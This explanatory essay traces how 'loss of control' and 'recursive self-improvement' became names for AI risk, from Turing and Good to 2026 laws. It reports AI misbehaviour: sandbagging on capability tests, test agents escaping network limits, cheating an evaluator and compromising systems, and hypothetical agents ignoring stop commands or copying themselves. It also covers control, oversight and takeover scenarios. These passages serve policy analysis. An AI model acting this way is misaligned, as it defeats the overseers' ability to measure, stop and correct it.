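# "Loss of control" and "recursive self-improvement" as names for AI risk, and the safeguards each leads to

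## What the two terms mean

Governments, AI companies and campaigners use two main terms for the danger that people will no longer be able to direct artificial intelligence: "loss of control" and "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Loss of control is a possible outcome. RSI is a process for making AI systems, and it may or may not lead to that outcome.

A working definition of loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from a body of 40 experts under the UN General Assembly, gives nearly the same definition. If an operator's stop command works only some of the time, control has been lost in this sense, even if no one has been harmed. Other definitions are stricter. Bengio, Clare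 and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a proposal for emergency response, adopts that stricter wording because it excludes anything short of catastrophe. An agent that escapes control for a weekend before engineers stop it therefore meets the looser definition but not the stricter one.

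As a working definition, RSI is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work better. This last step makes the process recursive. *ReSI* (2026) borrows the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction among three processes: self-modification, self-improvement within a fixed algorithm, and recursive self-improvement, where each version is better at improving the next. A chess program that plays against itself all night gets better at chess, but it won't improve more easily the next night unless it also gets better at designing training methods for chess programs.

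Simple arithmetic shows why recursive self-improvement attracts so much attention. Suppose a group of AI systems needs twelve months to build a successor that works twice as fast, and each successor can do the same. The next generation takes six months, the one after that three, and the total stays within two years however many generations follow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows for such faster-than-exponential growth as the extreme case, where AI systems improve themselves without people. It also notes that physical work, such as making better chips, cannot speed up at will, and that the weak self-improvement loops arguably already running still involve humans.

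Recursive self-improvement can involve more than a single program rewriting its own code, despite what the phrase suggests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the improvement loop can run through people, several AI agents, automated tests and computing infrastructure, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. More AI involvement in research does not by itself prove that such a loop exists.

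Definitions of recursive self-improvement also vary. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) counts any process in which an AI system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes and works with the revised version from then on. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that no such system exists yet. Much of the ordinary work at AI companies falls between these two definitions, and Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers with or without human direction, is easier to measure.

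### The surrounding vocabulary

People use both terms mostly when discussing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, from translation to programming. Newer models surpass older ones, so a model that was at the frontier in 2024 no longer is in 2026.

Developers increasingly run these models as AI agents, which use tools such as a browser or a computer to carry out many steps of a task on their own. When asked how to fix a faulty program, a chatbot gives advice, while an agent opens the files, edits them, runs the program and tries again if it crashes. Often nobody approves the individual steps, so a mistake can do damage before anyone intervenes.

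Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. "Pursues" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply consciousness. Misalignment can arise when developers reward a stand-in for what they want. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, but didn't make the answers more accurate. Misalignment can also arise when a system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

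Loss of control requires more than misalignment. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: the AI system must be capable enough to undermine human control, inclined to use that capability harmfully, and deployed in an environment that gives it the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can access, and what it has permission to do. For example, a model that answers customers' questions has few opportunities to undermine control, but if it had access to cloud computing, it could start up new machines or copy its own files elsewhere.

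Human oversight is the ability of people to see what a system does, judge it and intervene in time. People must be able to do all three. Engineers who read a log a week later can see and judge what an agent did, but they can't intervene because it has already finished. In one demanding form of oversight, called "human in the loop", a person approves each action before the system carries it out.

Containment means keeping a system inside a restricted environment, such as a computer with no internet connection. It is narrower than control, since a system can pursue the wrong thing while well contained or do exactly what its user asked with unrestricted internet access. Verma (2026) adds in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that containment and control both depend on detection, which in Verma's view has fallen behind what AI systems can do.

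Safeguards are technical, organisational or legal measures, such as containment and oversight, meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from AI. Developers and lawmakers often tie them to a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which a law or company policy requires stronger safeguards. For example, a rule might require a developer to restrict who can use a model if it passes a certain test of hacking skill. Companies write such rules into published safety frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that issued or updated one in 2025. The tests are the weak point in these rules, because in some experiments models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions.

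The usual division of AI risks has three parts. Misuse covers people who use AI to do harm, such as criminals who have it write malicious software. Malfunction covers AI systems that fail to work as their developers or users intend. The third part covers wider social effects, such as lost jobs or a decline in people's ability to think for themselves. (Many researchers call these effects "systemic risks", but EU law uses that name for large-scale harm from the most capable models.) In their report, Bengio and colleagues put loss of control under malfunction, although it overlaps with the other two groups. Someone could deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control, which would be misuse. People could also come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they give up control without any system resisting them, a social effect that the report calls passive loss of control. Handover,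 in which people deliberately give AI systems authority over decisions, differs from losing control by accident. RSI is not among the report's eight risks, and it would fit awkwardly in a list of harms because it is a process.

### What a name brings with it

The name people give a danger can also influence what they think should be done about it. Social scientists study this as framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, described it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A full frame includes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, though many frames lack one or more of these. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American news, which presented certain foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the judgement and American support for the other side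 as the remedy.

A frame's omissions matter as much as its contents. Entman illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the options were worded as lives saved, 72% preferred the certainty of saving 200 people to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were worded as deaths, only 22% chose the certain one, in which 400 people would die. The programmes were identical, so the experiment shows that wording alone can change a choice. "Loss of control" and "recursive self-improvement" describe different things, so the experiment is little evidence of how much these particular terms affect people's choices.

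A single term can convey a whole frame. Entman took this observation from the sociologist William Gamson, whose example was "affirmative action". Once such a term is widely accepted, a speaker who uses another risks losing credibility or not being understood.

As warnings about AI, the two terms fill Entman's four places roughly like this:

| Part of the frame | Loss of control | Recursive self-improvement |
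|---|---|---|
| Problem | People cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system | AI systems improve faster than people can check the results |
| Cause | Left open: misalignment, loose permissions and careless operation all fit | AI research that needs less and less human involvement |
| Judgement | Those responsible for the system failed to keep hold of it | Developers are starting something they may be unable to steer |
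| Remedy | Oversight, limits on access, a working way to shut systems down | Monitoring, limiting or slowing automated AI research |

The right-hand column applies only when the speaker uses RSI as a warning. Many researchers use the term for a goal, but they don't use "loss of control" that way. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) starts from the problem that research grows more expensive as it gets harder, and that further progress takes ever more human effort. It presents RSI as the remedy because RSI applies the research process to itself.

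### The four cases

Loss of control is an outcome and recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process, so either can occur without the other. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), lists self-improvement, deception and self-replication among the possible sources of loss of control. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, an explainer for the news site Axios, Scribner (2026) writes that reaching RSI is not a danger by itself. There are therefore four possible cases: both occur, only RSI occurs, only loss of control occurs, or neither occurs.

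People can run RSI and keep control of it. *ReSI* describes an AI research agent, AIDE², in which each accepted rewrite of the agent becomes the agent that the next round edits. If the operators fix the test in advance, can read every rewrite and can halt the rounds at any time, they have RSI in the looser sense and still control it. On a larger scale, Anthropic describes a future in which AI does most of the work of AI development while humans still choose the research directions and judge the results, and it thinks the evidence points that way. It is much less clear whether people could keep control of the fully autonomous version. Anthropic allows that well-aligned models might find safety methods that people have missed, or might stop if they could not.

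RSI could also end in loss of control. A model with a slight tendency to hide its errors might build a successor, choosing the training data and writing some of the tests, and pass on the tendency in a form that is a little stronger and harder to detect. After several generations, people might no longer be able to tell what the systems are doing or stop them. Anthropic describes a route of this kind, in which rare misalignment becomes more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. Scribner reports research in which unwanted traits passed from one model to another through training data, which gives part of this mechanism some support, but the full sequence remains hypothetical. Control could also be lost without any hidden tendency, if AI systems produce changes faster than people can review them and reviewers start approving changes without proper checks, so that oversight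 becomes a formality. Human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, but people there are still checking the code.

Loss of control can happen without RSI when an ordinary agent acts outside its permissions. For example, a company might give an agent access to its accounts to sort invoices. The agent finds a stored password, uses it to approve payments, and continues through a second login after staff block the first. It has not improved itself or anything else. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents in cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, got past network restrictions between May and July 2026. They also cheated an evaluator and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual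 steps. The agents were not building better AI, but for a time the people running them could not reliably constrain them.

Most AI use involves neither loss of control nor RSI. For example, a chatbot invents a court ruling, the lawyer notices, and human engineers correct the model in the next update. Use that involves neither can still be harmful. A criminal whose AI system writes malicious software exactly as instructed has full control of it, and no RSI is involved. Which cases belong in this group depends on the definitions. On the strictest reading of both terms, the group also includes the OpenAI incident, because people stopped the agents and the agents built no successors.

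## From Turing to the first AI summits, 1951 to 2024

The two terms have separate origins. Mathematicians of the early computer age wrote about control of any machine that outpaces the people running it. The idea of self-improvement goes back to a statistician's argument that a clever enough machine could design a cleverer one. Later writers combined the two ideas, but when governments took up the danger in 2023, they mostly spoke of control and left out self-improvement.

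### Machines that people cannot interfere with

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory behind the modern computer, argued in a 1951 lecture that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they began to think. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He pictured machines that never died and sharpened their wits by talking to one another. He took the idea of machines taking control from *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, in which a people destroys its machines out of fear.

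In another warning from 1951, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, but he thought that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He was concerned with humanity's standing, and by "control" he meant control of human affairs in general.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, addressed a more practical problem, which was how to stop a particular machine that is already running. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common assumption that a machine's makers can always step in and change its course because it can only give back what they put in. His example was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play,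 could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener wrote that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". This is escape only in a weak sense, since the programmer could still switch the machine off.

Wiener's stronger argument was that even if people can understand everything a machine does, it may act too fast for them to understand it in time. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no information about the body's position, so that the patient cannot stand. An off switch is likewise useless to an operator who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He concluded that if people use a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently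 interfere once we have started it", they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

This covers much of what the field now calls human oversight and misalignment, and it doesn't require a machine that builds better machines. Wiener thought machines could advance from fixed policies to ones that improve with learning, and he saw no specific limit to that advance, but his bottle factory example depends only on speed and a badly chosen goal.

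*Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought the phrase "control problem" to a wide readership. He used it for the problem of ensuring that a machine far more intelligent than people does what its makers want. Some of the solutions he described were forms of capability control, which limits what the system can do, for example by confining it or installing tripwires that shut it down. Others were forms of motivation selection, which shapes the system's goals. Bostrom expected capability control to work only for a time, because a capable enough system might persuade its keepers to release it, or behave well until confinement no longer mattered.

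Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the phrase "the Problem of Control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He attributed the problem to the standard way of building AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve that objective once it is off. Russell proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave.

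A small calculation shows why uncertainty helps. Suppose a household robot considers an action with a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the robot acts, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the action and lets the owner stop it, the owner permits the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is 6. A robot that works for the owner's benefit therefore does best by letting the owner switch it off. This result depends on the owner judging correctly and in time, so Wiener's problem of speed still applies.

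### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park, supplied the argument for self-improvement. In a 1959 report, excerpted in Stafforini's collection of quotations, he wrote that once engineers had designed a good enough machine, they could set it to designing a better one, and then "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". In 1965 he gave the idea its usual name, an "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones.

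Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated this as a chain of premises so that critics could see which one they had to deny. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. AI will lead to AI+ soon after.
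3. AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers was generous with time: "before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Good himself had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

Good's own reasoning supports the third premise. A machine more intelligent than people is better than people at designing machines, so it can design a better machine than any that people could design. People designed this machine, so it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

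Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on several conditions. He assumed that intelligence can be measured and compared across systems, which some people dispute. He also qualified every premise with "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of motivation, or active prevention. A government that stopped such research would be a defeater, so the argument doesn't make the explosion inevitable. The gains must also not shrink too quickly. If one generation improves on the last by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on, every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% above the starting point.

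Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers quotes the passage but stops just before this condition. *Intelligence Explosion*, a reference entry from You On AI, treats the condition as part of the concept, with good reason, because it turns Good's sentence from a promise into something closer to a warning.

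### Sudden and local, or gradual and shared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made "recursive self-improvement" the standard name for Good's mechanism among people who worried about it. In late 2008, he and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated how fast it was likely to happen in a series of blog posts. The institute later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a very fast rise in capability.

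Yudkowsky reserved "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that rewrites the algorithms it thinks with. Humans who invent farming or science get better at inventing things, but their brains stay the same, so he didn't count this. For example, programmers might ask an AI to find a better method of storing and retrieving memories. If the AI itself uses the old method, it can install the new one and tackle the next problem with a better memory.

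Yudkowsky used a bond to illustrate the difference a feedback loop makes. An owner who spends the interest every year collects the same amount each time, so total income grows linearly, y = m·t. An owner who reinvests it earns interest on the interest, so the total grows in proportion to its current size, dy/dt = m·y, which makes the growth exponential. He warned that no such equation would describe a real self-improving AI. He used the example to argue that past trends are a poor guide to the future once a new feedback loop appears.

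Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to stall or to explode, with only a narrow range between, like a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.9994 further neutrons on average, a thousand neutrons dwindle to two or three after 10,000 rounds. If each releases 1.0006, they multiply to about 400,000. One of his examples of stalling was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that computers can run. It may make itself faster once and then be unable to improve further. Another was Eurisko, an early AI program that improved some of its own rules of thumb and then stopped making progress.

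Hanson doubted that a single project could pull so far ahead of everyone else. He imagined a company, UberTool, that secretly uses its tools to improve those tools until it can dominate most industries, and asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who deliberately built tools to help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in San Francisco. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without displacing anyone. Hanson thought this happened because tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

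Much of the disagreement was therefore about where improvements come from. If a few deep insights account for most of the gain, one group could find them and get far ahead, whereas many small discoveries that leak to competitors would move the whole field forward together. Hanson also pointed out that being able to change one's own design doesn't necessarily mean knowing how to change it well.

One brief exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson bore directly on safeguards. Yudkowsky had written that his argument would still hold if the AI's rise took two years. Hanson replied that if outsiders noticed the AI after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

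Yudkowsky and Hanson had no self-improving AI to observe, so Yudkowsky reasoned from evolution and the human brain, and Hanson from the economics of growth. They did not reach agreement. Hanson also expected AI to begin with human brains copied into computers, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying has. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the researcher Paul Christiano took up the case for gradual change, revisiting some of Hanson's arguments in 2018 and adding new ones.

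Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave a formula that fits both views. The rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals the effort applied to improving it, divided by the difficulty of further improvement. When the system supplies most of the effort itself, its intelligence grows exponentially if the difficulty stays constant, but only at a steady rate if the difficulty rises in step with its intelligence. Bostrom thought a fast rise fairly likely, which for him made the control problem urgent, because people might get no second attempt at solving it.

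Recursive self-improvement appeared in one early set of policy principles. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published 23 principles after a conference at Asilomar in California. One, headed "Recursive Self-Improvement", called for "strict safety and control measures" on systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly.

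### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023, six years later, the same institute used different words for a much larger audience. The Future of Life Institute published its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter's four questions, quoted in Coyne (2023), *Using AI to cheat*, were about propaganda, jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and control. The last was "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

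The letter used "control" in more than one sense. The institute also wrote that AI companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that no one, including their creators, could "reliably control". A race is out of control when competitors cannot slow down without falling behind, a system is out of control when its operators cannot direct it, and a civilisation is out of control when people no longer decide its course. This breadth probably helped the phrase "loss of control" enter politics, since people worried about jobs or corporate power could accept it without having a view on machines that redesign themselves.

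The Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute was not seeking a ban on all AI research or on products already in use. No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one.

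On 30 May a different organisation, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed.

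The statement used neither "loss of control" nor "recursive self-improvement". It named extinction as the risk but didn't specify how AI might cause it, so signatories could have had an engineered virus, a war or a runaway machine in mind. It also contained no specific demands. The organisers kept it short on purpose because, according to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The brevity allowed the heads of leading AI companies to sign alongside their critics, though other critics argued that talk of extinction served the industry.

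"Loss of control" had an advantage over "extinction" as a basis for official work, because testers can try to find out whether a model evades monitoring or copies itself, while there is no comparable test for extinction. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, used both ideas in a speech in October 2023, a few days before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases, "humanity could lose control of AI completely".

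### The first official texts

The British government prepared a discussion paper for the summit, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, with a section on loss of control. The paper described two ways this could happen. People might "increasingly hand over control of important decisions to AI systems" because of economic and geopolitical pressure, or future systems might "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The paper noted that the second possibility was contested. Later texts would often treat the two separately. The paper called for more research and imposed no duties.

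President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 imposed duties. It defined a class of powerful models by the serious risks they could pose, and gave three examples: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The third is narrower than loss of control in the working sense, because it requires concealment. It would not cover an agent that openly ignored a stop command, or a system to which people had gradually surrendered their judgement.

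Companies developing such models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, model security and the results of safety tests, including any for "self-replication or propagation". Until officials set a more exact threshold, this applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring regular reports but never finalized it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had been in force for less than fifteen months and was the only binding American text of the period to mention evasion of human control.

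On the day Biden signed the order, the G7 group of large democracies issued a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that came closer to describing self-improvement. It listed models that copy themselves and models "training other models" among the risks developers should examine. A model that trains a better model is one step of recursive self-improvement, but the code did not use that term or specify what developers should do if they found such an ability.

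The summit opened two days later at Bletchley Park. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They listed these issues alongside deliberate misuse and acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. An "issue of control" could be anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to a system that nobody can shut down. Such vague wording may have been needed to get so many governments to sign.

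The programme for the summit's first day assigned unpredictable advances in AI capability and loss of control to separate round tables. This suggests one reason why officials preferred to speak of losing control. Governments could agree that it would be bad without taking a side on whether AI progress would be explosive or gradual, the question that had divided Yudkowsky and Hanson.

The declaration called for governments to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies suited to them, but set no binding rules. As a result, Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models, and the governments at the summit backed an international scientific report chaired by Bengio.

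An interim version of that report appeared in May 2024, days before a second summit in Seoul. Bengio and his colleagues described loss of control as a set of possible futures in which "society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced general-purpose AI agents", even once the agents are clearly causing harm. This standard is stricter than Biden's, because a single successful deception would not meet it. According to the report, experts broadly agreed that the systems of the time posed no significant risk of this kind because they were not capable enough. They disagreed about later systems, with some calling such scenarios implausible and others likely. The interim report made no recommendations. A full report followed in 2025, and the 2026 edition raised the standard further.

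At the Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May, ten countries and the European Union issued a leaders' declaration that mainly promised cooperation on safety, innovation and inclusion. A more specific statement by ministers from 27 countries and the European Union recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", whether by getting around safeguards, manipulation and deception, or "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human permission. The word "propensity" mattered because it meant testers should examine what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. China, which had signed the Bletchley declaration, did not sign the ministers' statement.

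The ministers intended to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds beyond which risks would be too severe without further safeguards. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, set no common thresholds. A separate promise by 16 companies in Seoul had more effect. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could choose which risks to cover, including whether to cover loss of control, automated AI research or both. Most of the companies published a framework, though some missed the deadline, and no authority could enforce the promise.

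### The Beijing red lines

The clearest exception to the official preference for "control" came from scientists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together mainly Chinese and Western experts, met in Beijing in March 2024. Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao were among those who signed a statement proposing five red lines for AI. One, "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This also covered the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater ability. The other four red lines concerned the pursuit of power, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception.

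The Beijing line covers a case that Biden's order left out. Suppose an AI system openly designs a more capable successor and follows every instruction, while its operators watch but have not approved the project. The system crosses the Beijing line even though it does not use deception to evade oversight. If the operators approve the work and take part in it, the line no longer applies, even if the system does nearly all of the research. The rule therefore guards against self-improvement without human involvement, but offers less protection once human approval is a formality.

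The signatories asked governments to require registration of models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. They also called on developers to demonstrate that their systems would not cross the red lines and to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. These requests were not binding, and no government adopted the red lines that year.

Two months later the ministers in Seoul used similar language about replication without human approval, but paired it with "adaptation" where the Beijing statement had "improvement". They may simply have followed the testers of AI models, who had used the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" since 2023. Still, the two words differ considerably in meaning. A system that finds a new server after its operators close the old one has adapted, but it may not have become any better at designing AI.

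The scientists' emphasis also shifted. When they met again for the dialogues in Venice in September 2024, they opened their statement with a warning about "loss of human control or malicious use". They asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund independent research into verifying one another's safety claims.

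## Loss of control in law and official reports, 2025 and early 2026

Between January 2025 and March 2026, lawmakers in Europe and the United States wrote loss of control into rules for AI companies, and scientists analysed it in two long official reports. None of the main texts from this period treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a separate risk. Those that mention self-improvement or automated AI research describe it as an ability to test for, a possible cause of loss of control, or a mark of superintelligence.

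### Six definitions compared

Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the scientific report that governments had backed at Bletchley, appeared in full in January 2025, and Bengio and colleagues published the next edition in February 2026. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) appeared in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it to show companies how to comply with the EU's AI Act.

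California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. Its text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). On the same day, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and approved its final wording in March 2026.

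| Text | Who has lost control | Of what | For how long | Is harm required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, January 2025 | Everyone | One or more general-purpose AI systems | There is no clear path to regaining control | No |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Everyone | One or more general-purpose AI systems | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No |
| EU code of practice | "Humans" | One of the most capable general-purpose models | Not specified | No |
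| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as a catastrophic risk | The developer or user | A frontier model | Not specified | Yes: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as an incident to report | Not specified | A frontier model | Not specified | Yes: a death or bodily injury |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Designers or operators | Any AI system | Not specified | Only in one of seven alternatives |

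These definitions can classify the same incident differently. Suppose a company's agent ignores a stop command on Friday evening, copies its own files to a rented server and keeps running until engineers shut it down on Sunday. Nobody is injured, and the damage is small. The incident fits the EU's definition, because people could not reliably shut the agent down for two days, and it fits several of the alternatives in the Senate bill's definition. It probably doesn't fit the definition in either international report, since the engineers regained control quickly and at little expense. Under the California and New York laws, it is not a loss-of-control incident, because nobody was hurt.

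The two international reports differ only in the last condition of their definitions. In 2025, Bengio described systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 definition instead requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. If engineers spend a month without any idea how to stop a system and then find a cheap fix, the 2025 definition arguably covers that month, but the 2026 definition doesn't. Both definitions require a system to be outside anyone's control, so neither covers a model that thieves steal and direct themselves, even though its developer has lost control of it.

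Neither edition's definition of loss of control includes harm, although both editions discuss outcomes as severe as human extinction. The 2025 edition points out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. An AI system could likewise be beyond anyone's control but do limited damage.

The EU code describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "reliably" means the description also covers a model that obeys most of the time. The code mentions irreversibility only as one of six features that can contribute to a risk being systemic in the EU's sense.

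California's lawmakers used two different standards. One, in their definition of catastrophic risk, covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" if a single incident could cause harm on the scale shown in the table. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a policy paper from an advocacy group, summarises this clause as "loss of control". But "evading" is narrower, since it suggests that the model gets away from someone. If a developer dismisses the engineers who understand its model and can no longer steer it, the developer has lost control even though the model hasn't evaded anyone.

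The California law lists "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" as a reportable incident. Injury to one person is enough, but the law doesn't define loss of control. Companies, and eventually courts, will have to decide whether a dangerous answer from a model counts as loss of control or only as an error.

New York copied much of this. It uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. IRMI's guide for the insurance industry, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, has a list of incidents that includes California's loss-of-control clause word for word.

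Both lists also include a clause that can apply even if no one is injured. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The weekend escape might fall under this clause if the agent had hidden what it was doing.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the broadest definition. An AI system is in a "loss-of-control scenario" if it does any of seven things, which range from subverting a shutdown mechanism to behaving "contrary to its instruction or programming". A shop's chatbot would qualify if it discussed a competitor's prices after the shop told it not to. The bill would have officials measure how likely such incidents are for each advanced system. If they applied the definition literally, nearly every system would score badly, and Congress would learn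 little about which ones are dangerous.

### What companies have to do

Of these texts, only the European and Californian rules are in force in December 2026. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a page that tracks the Senate bill, lists no action after the bill was referred to a committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The international reports have no legal force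 and recommend no policies.

The EU code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must still comply with the AI Act and find another way to show that it does. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the code's section on severe risks.

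Signatories must assess loss of control for each covered model, whether or not they think it likely. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this applies to four risks in all. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each one, the European Commission's code sets out these steps:

1. The company writes scenarios for how the risk could arise from its model.
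2. It tests the model, including with open-ended tests that look for behaviour nobody expected.
3. It estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.
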